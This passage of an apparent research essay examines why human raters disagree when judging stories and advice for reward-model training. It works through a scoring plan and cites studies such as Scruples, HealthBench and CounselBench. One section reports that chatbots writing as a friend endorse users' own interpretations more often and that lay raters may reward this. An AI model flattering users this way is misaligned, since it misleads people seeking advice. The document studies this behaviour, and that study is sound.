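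That fits the conflicting results, but the study can't establish that expertise is the cause. The ratings by lay readers and critics came from different datasets, with different stories, lengths and rating scales. If sentence length varies a lot in one collection and hardly at all in another, it will matter more in the first, whoever reads it. The measure of importance also has no direction, so sentence length can matter equally to two readers when one prefers long sentences and the other short ones.

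A better test would give both groups the same texts. MultiPref did this for chatbot responses, and Jha found some pairs where the experts agreed on one response and the crowd workers agreed on the other. Such pairs could be much more common among stories. A better test would also ask both groups again some weeks later, because experts might agree more with each other only because each expert is more consistent. LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench and LiteraryTaste can't be used to check this, as none was designed to collect a second judgment from the same reader.

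### A scoring plan for twenty story pairs

Suppose a developer wants to compare two reward models, X and Y, on twenty pairs of stories, where both stories in a pair were written for the same prompt. She first decides whose taste the models should predict. If she chooses regular readers of short fiction, she recruits twenty of them and randomly splits them into two panels of ten.

The developer uses the first panel's votes to sort the pairs, calling a pair contested if at least three of the ten readers choose the less popular story, and agreed otherwise. The second panel then judges the same pairs, and she uses only its votes to score the models. If one panel did both jobs, some pairs would count as agreed only because the votes happened to align, and those same votes would make the labels look more certain than they are.

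Suppose twelve pairs are agreed and eight are contested. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second panel splits 9-1 on every agreed pair and 6-4 on every contested one. The developer has already used temperature scaling on other pairs to turn reward gaps into forecasts.

On the agreed pairs, both models give a probability of 0.9 to the story they score higher, and both pick the panel's favourite 11 times out of 12. On the contested pairs, X still gives its pick a probability of 0.9 and matches the panel's majority on six of the eight, while Y gives its pick 0.55 and matches the majority on four.

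On the eight contested pairs, the squared error for X is 0.3² on six and 0.5² on two, an average of 0.13. For Y it is 0.05² on four and 0.15² on four, an average of 0.0125. The developer subtracts 0.24/9, or about 0.027, from each average to correct for the small panel.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, all 20 pairs | 85% | 75% |
| Majority accuracy, 12 agreed pairs | 92% | 92% |
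| Corrected squared error, 8 contested pairs | 0.10 | −0.01 |

A benchmark with majority labels for all twenty pairs would put X ten points ahead, and one that dropped the contested pairs would score the models equally. Separate results for the contested and uncontested pairs favour Y. The models predict shared taste equally well, but X's confident predictions overstate how far readers agree on the contested pairs, while Y's error is small enough to be sampling error. X's two extra matches with the majority are weak evidence, because ten readers drawn from an evenly divided population will split 5-5 only a quarter of the time, and many 6-4 majorities would disappear or reverse with a new panel.

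To find out why readers split on the eight contested pairs, the developer asks the second panel to judge them again a month later, with the stories in the opposite order. Suppose 60 of the 80 repeat judgments (75%) match the first round. In a 6-4 split, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of readers agree, or 47%. The formula for self-agreement then gives a variance between readers of (0.75 − 0.47)/2, or about 0.14. That is about 53% of the total variance in the votes, so roughly half of the disagreement is stable and the rest is inconsistency. Some of the stable part may come from readers who remember their first choice, since a story is easier to remember than advice about a necklace.

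If only 47% of the repeat judgments had matched, these pairs would show no sign of individual taste, and a personalised reward model could learn nothing from them. In either case, the developer has no grounds for marking a model wrong because it scores the text that four readers preferred above the one that six preferred.

The whole plan takes 480 judgments. At LitBench's average of 550 words per story, each judgment takes about five minutes, so the reading takes 40 hours in total. Twenty pairs are enough to test the procedure but not to rank models, because a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to nearly 100%. With several hundred pairs, the developer could save money by repeating only a random sample of the contested pairs.

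## Advice

Unlike a reader choosing between two stories, a rater comparing two pieces of advice is usually judging for someone else, based on a message that leaves out most of that person's circumstances. Advice can also do harm even if every rater prefers it, as when a warm reply tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

### Whether to leave a job to care for a parent

Suppose an American user writes that her mother has had a stroke and can't manage alone, and asks whether to quit a secure job to look after her. Response A advises her to keep the job, ask for leave and arrange paid help. Response B advises her to quit, because she can find another job later but may not have long with her mother.

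| Rater | Choice | Reason | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | Assumes the family can afford paid help | Missing fact |
| Omar | B | Thinks the asker has already decided and wants support | Guess about the asker |
| Mei | B | Believes a parent's care comes before a career | Values |
| Jonas | A | Believes nobody should give up their livelihood for a parent | Values |
| Carla | B | Thinks the asker would lose her job if she took leave | Mistake about the law |

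B wins 3-2. But Carla is probably wrong, since US federal law gives many employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent. If she learns this and switches, A wins 3-2. If Ruth then learns that the family can't afford help and switches too, B wins again.

If Carla would withdraw her label, it is a labelling error and the developer should correct or drop it. The same applies to the label of a rater who chose B because she thought nobody improves after a stroke.

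Ruth hasn't made an error, because the request doesn't mention money. She judged what someone who can afford help should do. The developer can add the person's finances to the prompt and ask again, or store her assumption with the label. If the developer does neither, a reward model trained on her label will partly learn what raters assume about strangers' finances.

Only the person who asked the question can say whether Omar correctly guessed what she wants. Hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of what strangers think she wants, which may not be what she wants. Mei and Jonas really do differ in their values, so both of their labels should stay in the data.

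A developer could sort votes like these by showing each rater the request twice, once with enough money for paid help and once without. Ruth would change her choice, while Mei would choose B both times.

### Scruples and the best achievable score

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) is an early collection of such disagreements. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from readers. The median anecdote had eight verdicts. Readers blamed the other person in 54.4% of verdicts, the writer in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%. In the remaining 2.1%, they asked for more information. Readers can fill gaps with assumptions, as Ruth did, so this low figure doesn't show that the anecdotes were usually complete.

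Lourie and colleagues estimated how well any model could do when readers disagree. They imagined an oracle that is given the exact split of the community's opinion on each anecdote but not how a particular reader will vote. To estimate its score, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how common different label distributions are across the collection. They then updated it with the votes on each anecdote and averaged the oracle's score over the label distributions that remained plausible.

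Suppose there are only two verdicts, and every vote share from 0 to 100% is equally common in the collection. After three unanimous votes, the best estimate of the vote share is 80%, not 100%, and there is a 94% chance that most of the community agrees with the three raters. After a 2-1 split, there is a 69% chance that most of the community agrees with the two. The oracle should therefore match about 94% of the unanimous labels and 69% of the split ones. In a simulation with three raters per item, the method's estimate of the oracle's accuracy was off by about 1%.

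On *Scruples*, the oracle's estimated F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for people and 0.31 for the best model. F1 here is a measure of accuracy that gives the five verdicts equal weight. A person can score lower than the oracle because she may hold a minority view. The models are from 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works for any dataset with several votes per item. It assumes that readers vote independently, although on Reddit they can see earlier comments.

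Lourie and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of possible vote shares. A single forecast of 50% could mean that people are evenly divided, or that everyone agrees but the model can't predict which side they take. For the job request, an even split would be a reason to take care in recommending either option, while an uncertain prediction would be a reason to improve the model.

A newer dataset from the same forum contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of language model verdicts that called it acceptable. Across a panel of models, the two shares differed by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly.

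The researchers conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when people largely agree. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always outputs the majority verdict will be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do. But the models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The ten most common values in the models' reasons, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values mentioned, compared with 35% for the ten most common in people's reasons.

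Russo and colleagues kept only verdicts that blamed the author or the other person, so their data can't show when readers thought that nobody was wrong or that they needed more facts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which studies how to allocate scarce resources, instead treats indecision as something a model should reproduce.

Verdicts about blame are also only indirect evidence of how much people disagree about advice. Readers may agree that someone treated her brother unfairly but disagree about what she should do next.

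### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgments of whether a chatbot's response meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. About 94% of cases had only two physicians, so most disagreements were ties with no majority label. Because 77% of all judgments were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so κ is a little below 0.4.

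In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when they might have to fill in missing facts, but no more often than usual when the medical question was unsettled. They may largely agree that a response should state the uncertainty in such cases.

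Borgohain and Mariathas argue from this result that evaluations should supply more context. That is sensible, but they didn't test this by adding the missing facts to any prompt and asking again. Prompts with gaps may also come with criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether a response asked for enough context. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it might remain even with better prompts.

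No physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Professional training doesn't guarantee stable labels. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, an abnormality that is hard to classify, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

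### Professional norms and popular answers

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental health professionals rate answers to 100 questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had answers from three language models and the top-voted answer from a human therapist. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who wrote it. They also flagged medical advice, meaning diagnostic or therapeutic guidance that only a licensed professional should provide.

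| Source | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Flagged as medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 8% |
| Top-voted therapist | 2.60 | 17% |

The popular answers from therapists had the lowest quality score and the most flags, which shows that an answer can be popular without impressing other professionals. It doesn't show that forum users vote for the worse answers, because the professionals didn't rate any answers with fewer votes.

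Llama's answers scored a full point higher than GPT-4's but drew twice as many flags. A developer who recorded only that raters preferred Llama would lose the information about medical advice. Raters could also answer "I am not sure" about medical advice and factual accuracy. The researchers added this option after some experts in a pilot study were uncertain, which a forced yes or no would have hidden.

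The professionals' overall ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, but this doesn't show that they agreed more than the HealthBench physicians did. The figures aren't comparable because the professionals rated four often very different answers on a scale, while the physicians gave a yes-or-no judgment on one criterion.

Lay raters can also miss things that professionals notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot responses to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. They distinguish soothing the user from endorsing her interpretation of events. In the job example, a response soothes if it calls her distress understandable, and endorses if it agrees that her brother is selfish for not helping.

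Two clinically trained raters both found endorsement in a response in 30 cases, and most of the lay raters (about three per response) detected it in 18 of them (60%). Lay raters also found the chatbot's responses about equally helpful whether it wrote as a friend or as a therapist, although it endorsed users' views more often as a friend.

Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings have a blind spot for endorsement. The detection result supports this better than the helpfulness ratings do. Across all responses, the friend agreed with users' interpretation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. If the gap was similar in the responses that lay raters saw, and raters gave each endorsing response one extra point for helpfulness, the friend's average would be 0.13 higher than the therapist's. The observed difference was 0.10, so lay raters may have liked endorsement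 quite a lot.

The professional standard for endorsement is itself uncertain. The two trained raters agreed less on endorsement (κ = 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) than on soothing (κ = 0.80). Chi and colleagues also acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. They didn't measure its effect on anyone.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports a similar gap between experts and other people. Participants rated how confident they would be in following advice about abuse that involves technology, and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between responses that experts considered perfect and those with flaws. Following flawed advice about such abuse could put someone in danger even if they find it easy to follow.

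Training can bring raters closer to a professional standard. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), six reviewers of counselling responses matched a reference standard on 79% of judgments in the second round and agreed with each other on 76%. This shows that they had largely learned the standard, but it doesn't show whether the people asking for help would accept it.

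### Choosing for oneself and for the asker

Rating tasks differ in whose preference they ask for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked their own questions and chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), raters guessed which of two systems the user in a dialogue would find more satisfying. Two raters agreed on 47% of 175 pairs (κ = 0.19), and on 65% of the pairs where neither called a tie (κ = 0.30). People guessing a user's preference can therefore disagree a lot, even when their criteria include the user's communication style.

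The 47% can't be compared with the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The 68% is the share of comparisons in which participants preferred the same response again, so it measures how consistent each person was with their own earlier choices. The tasks were also different.

Other studies suggest that what people rate highly for others may differ from what they want for themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Howe and colleagues that used 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice above the columnists', but most still preferred to talk to a human about their own problems. Someone can think a chatbot writes better advice and still want a person to listen.

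In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, coaches and others with experience of giving advice to compare replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. These raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments. Kumar and colleagues describe such chatbot advice as structured and coach-like. But when they surveyed 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like or ordinary chatbot than with a coach-like one. The students and the raters were different people, so we can't tell whether someone who ranks coach-like advice highest would choose another kind for their own problem.

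The wording of the question put to raters also affected which advice they ranked highest. In a second study, raters ranked human comments polished by a language model highest overall, but ranked polished GPT-4o replies highest for long-term benefit. Nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice to see which replies helped, so the raters were predicting long-term benefit.

A direct test would have the asker and several raters judge the same responses. Each rater would say which response she would want in the asker's position and which she thinks the asker would want. For example, a rater might want response B for herself but correctly guess that the asker wants response A. The developer could then see which of the two answers better predicts the asker's own choice.

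### Opinion, professional norms or the asker

The standard a reward model should meet is disputed. One option is to predict the spread of opinion, as Lourie and colleagues and Russo and colleagues do for moral verdicts. This makes sense for the disagreement between Mei and Jonas, since no expert can settle how much a daughter owes her mother. Russo and colleagues also argue that people in ambiguous situations benefit from seeing several viewpoints. But the spread also includes Carla's mistake and Omar's guess. Lourie and colleagues also warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate in another.

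Professional norms are a better standard for claims about medicine or law and for risks that lay people overlook. Professionals can still disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did. A written guideline might be more stable, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion by Mutisya and colleagues that relying on expert opinion instead of such guidelines may increase disagreement. But even if a guideline on stroke care specifies the help the mother needs, it may not settle who should give up a career to provide it.

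A third view is that good advice is what the asker would endorse. She knows her finances, her mother and her own priorities, and she bears most of the consequences. But it is hard to decide when to ask her. Right after reading, she may prefer whichever response agrees with her, while a year later her choice may depend on luck, such as how well her mother recovered. The choice she would make with all the relevant facts is a more attractive standard, but nobody can observe it directly.

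A developer can combine these standards. She could first reject responses that make false legal or medical claims or clearly breach professional norms, even if raters prefer them. She could then judge the rest by the asker's choice or, where she doesn't have it, by the vote share of informed raters. The hard cases are those where an asker knowingly wants something that professionals would advise against, because the developer has to decide how far to respect that choice and can't settle this by collecting more votes.

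### Responses that ask questions or give several views

Suppose that in response C, the chatbot asks the user whether she can afford paid help and whether her employer offers leave. Suppose also that B would be best for 60% of the people who might send her message and A for the other 40%. Giving everyone B serves 60% of them well, while asking first could serve all of them well but takes one more message. A rater who sees only the first reply may well choose B, because it gives advice and C doesn't. The language model judge in WildBench likewise usually preferred the other response when a chatbot asked for clarification.

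*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes a fairer way to compare a clarifying question with a direct answer. A simulated user answers the question, and the rater sees the chatbot's next response before choosing. If the two options turn out equally good, the direct answer wins, so a chatbot gains nothing by asking unnecessary questions. For advice, the developer would also have to describe the asker's circumstances to raters, who otherwise can't know how she would reply.

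A developer could use the method of *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) to find out which questions are worth asking. *ClarifyDelphi* showed each of 6,425 situations to five people, who imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice or a judgment. Each person wrote a question whose answer would help them respond. If a request mentioned a daughter and four of five people asked whether she could afford paid help, the developer would have good evidence that the request lacks an important fact.

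A response that sets out several views can also lose because it is everyone's second choice. Suppose response D explains the case for quitting and the case for staying, and 60% of raters rank the responses B-D-A while 40% rank them A-D-B. D loses to B by 60% to 40%, so a benchmark with majority labels penalises a reward model that scores D above B. Yet 40% of raters rank B last, and none rank D last. If everyone finds D acceptable and that 40% finds B unacceptable, the developer has a good reason to give D to a user whose values she doesn't know. She can check by asking raters whether each response is acceptable, as the Malaysian study did.

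A response isn't good just because it covers several views. A user who has already explained her finances and priorities may need a recommendation, and a list of considerations would then be evasive. A response also shouldn't present Carla's belief about leave as one side of a debate.
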